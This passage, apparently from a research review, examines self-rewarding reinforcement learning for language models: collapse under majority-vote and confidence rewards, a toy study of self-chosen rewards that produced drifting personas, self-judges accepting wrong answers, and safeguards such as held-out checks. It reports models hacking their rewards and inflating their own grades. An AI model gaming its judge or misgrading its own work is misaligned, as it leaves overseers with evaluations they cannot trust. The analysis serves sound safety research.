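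$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each such update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right one 35%, and various others 25%. With $\beta = 1$, three full updates raise the wrong answer to 93% and reduce the right one to 4%. If the right answer had started at 40%, it would have reached 93%. Real training takes smaller steps, but repeated steps push in the same direction. He et al. call this sharpening and extend the analysis to rewards based on a model's confidence.

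Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

Training on six problems where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong still corrected the model's answers to two problems outside the training set. The same two had turned from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the model was already close to solving them. The result shows that sharpening on some problems can improve answers to others, but not how often it will.

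On a set of about 17,000 maths problems, training with majority voting at first matched or beat training with true answers, then got worse even as its reward kept rising. The team tried five kinds of reward that the model gave itself and tuned each one. Nearly all settings eventually failed, and even the most stable lasted only about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying token probabilities favoured very short answers. Rewards based on average entropy or average log-likelihood led to repetition, which is also a risk with cross-model entropy. Majority voting and the confidence measure that Zhao, Kang and colleagues used broke down most slowly.

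Small datasets were much safer. Over 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more began to hack the reward. Even training on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong improved scores on two maths competitions. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally, and they recommend such rewards mainly for adapting a model to a particular set of test problems.

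The paper also proposes using the time to collapse to choose a model for ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from later training with true answers. The paper describes this test as free of labels, but the test still requires the true answers because it defines collapse by comparing the self-given reward with the true one.

Self-verification was a partial exception. In the Countdown game, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target, the model checked its own expressions. Its verdicts became less accurate at around step 200 and then recovered, while the true success rate kept rising. Checking an expression takes only arithmetic and is easier than finding a valid one. Without instruction tuning, the 1.7B model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

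### Sixty runs without a right answer

Some rewards can't be checked against anything. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let the chat model Qwen3.5-2B set its own reward with no criteria. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, a follow-up prompt asked what reward from 0 to 9 it wanted, and GRPO trained it on the number it gave. In half of the 60 runs, the follow-up told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, the follow-up simply asked for a grade.

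All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet they ended with very different personas. Some models claimed human-like feelings, some declared love for the universe or loyalty to the Party, and some produced strings of hyphenated words. One praised its own reply as a complete, well-structured draft worth 10 out of 10. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Later versions called themselves names including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

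Zhong calls this mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. The claims of consciousness or suffering need particular care, because many of the trained models tended to answer "Yes" to any question.

The self-given grades carried little information from the start. When asked to grade an answer, the untrained model gave a single number in only 71 of 248 cases, and 42 of those were a 9. Because the grades barely distinguished between answers, chance differences early in training may have determined which style got reinforced. That would explain why the runs diverged, though no experiment tests it. Ordinary self-rewarding gives the judge a rubric and usually limits drift with a reference model or fresh restarts, so its results should vary less.

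### What carries over to chat

Open-ended chat has no hidden answer to check against, and the usual final test, AlpacaEval 2, uses another language model to judge the same text. In Zhou's transfer results, the self-judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose by 26 points, Llama's by 9 and Gemma's by 15, so judges from other model families showed between a third and three-fifths of the inflation. A higher win rate after self-training may therefore be partly inflated, even when the benchmark's judge had no part in the training.

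The size of the effect does not carry over to chat answers, which are rarely simply right or wrong, so there is no accuracy figure for computing the largest possible gap. Some of what makes an answer convincing, such as clear structure and a direct reply, is also part of what users want. The collapse times also come from maths, and He and colleagues leave general self-rewarding methods out of their analysis. The closest parallel is a factual claim or calculation within a chat answer, where a judge may reward confidence instead of truth.

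Chat has rough equivalents to committing first. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong maths answers on MT-Bench when it solved the problem itself first. Shi and colleagues gave their self-judge references, and Weng and colleagues used rubrics, both of which fix part of the standard before the judge reads an answer. Zhou proposes committed rubrics as future work. They would be a weaker check than an exact match, because a judge would still have to decide whether a persuasive answer meets each criterion.

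### Whether the usual safeguards are enough

A defender of self-rewarding can reply that the earlier methods avoided collapse by running for only a few rounds, controlling length and using outside signals. Some of these safeguards are more reliable than others.

Stopping early works when the reward is informative at first, as it was for Rentschler and Roberts. But they use validation accuracy as the signal to stop, which requires labels. Limiting training to a few rounds doesn't help if the judge already accepts most errors. Zhou's model inflated its pass rate in just two rounds of at most 96 training steps. Its accuracy never collapsed, so a check for falling performance would have missed the problem. In Meta-Rewarding, the judge's scores had also clustered towards the maximum by the second round of judge training.

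Length control removes only one symptom. Zhou's Gemma answers grew longer in the runs that went wrong, so a length check might have caught those runs. But the Qwen answers that fooled the judge became shorter on average, and their errors were in the arithmetic, which a length-controlled win rate would not correct for.

Freezing the judge is a related safeguard, and Zhu and colleagues found that it stopped most of the further decline on safety questions. But it prevents only the feedback from a judge that is getting worse. When Rentschler and Roberts used frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma models as judges, the policy's accuracy still peaked and then fell.

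The evidence is strongest for outside signals that contain information about the task which the policy can't get around by writing persuasively. True answers for one prompt in a hundred were enough to stabilise the maths judge. Another model's opinion of the same text is a much weaker safeguard, as the three-family panel showed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) argues more generally that an AI judge passes on its blind spots, and that a policy and judge which adapt to each other often settle into those blind spots instead of removing them. Reward models such as PairRM and ArmoRM fall in between, because they carry information from earlier human or strong-model rankings but still score the text the policy writes.

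None of this proves that the chat gains from self-grading were reward hacking. The gains were also large when scored by judges that took no part in training, which suggests that many of the answers did improve. But those experiments had no hidden check on the chat answers, so the absence of a visible collapse is weak evidence that the self-judge kept grading accurately. A chat project could easily add such a check by mixing in some questions with known answers, hiding those answers from the judge, and tracking whether the judge's pass rate diverges from the true accuracy.
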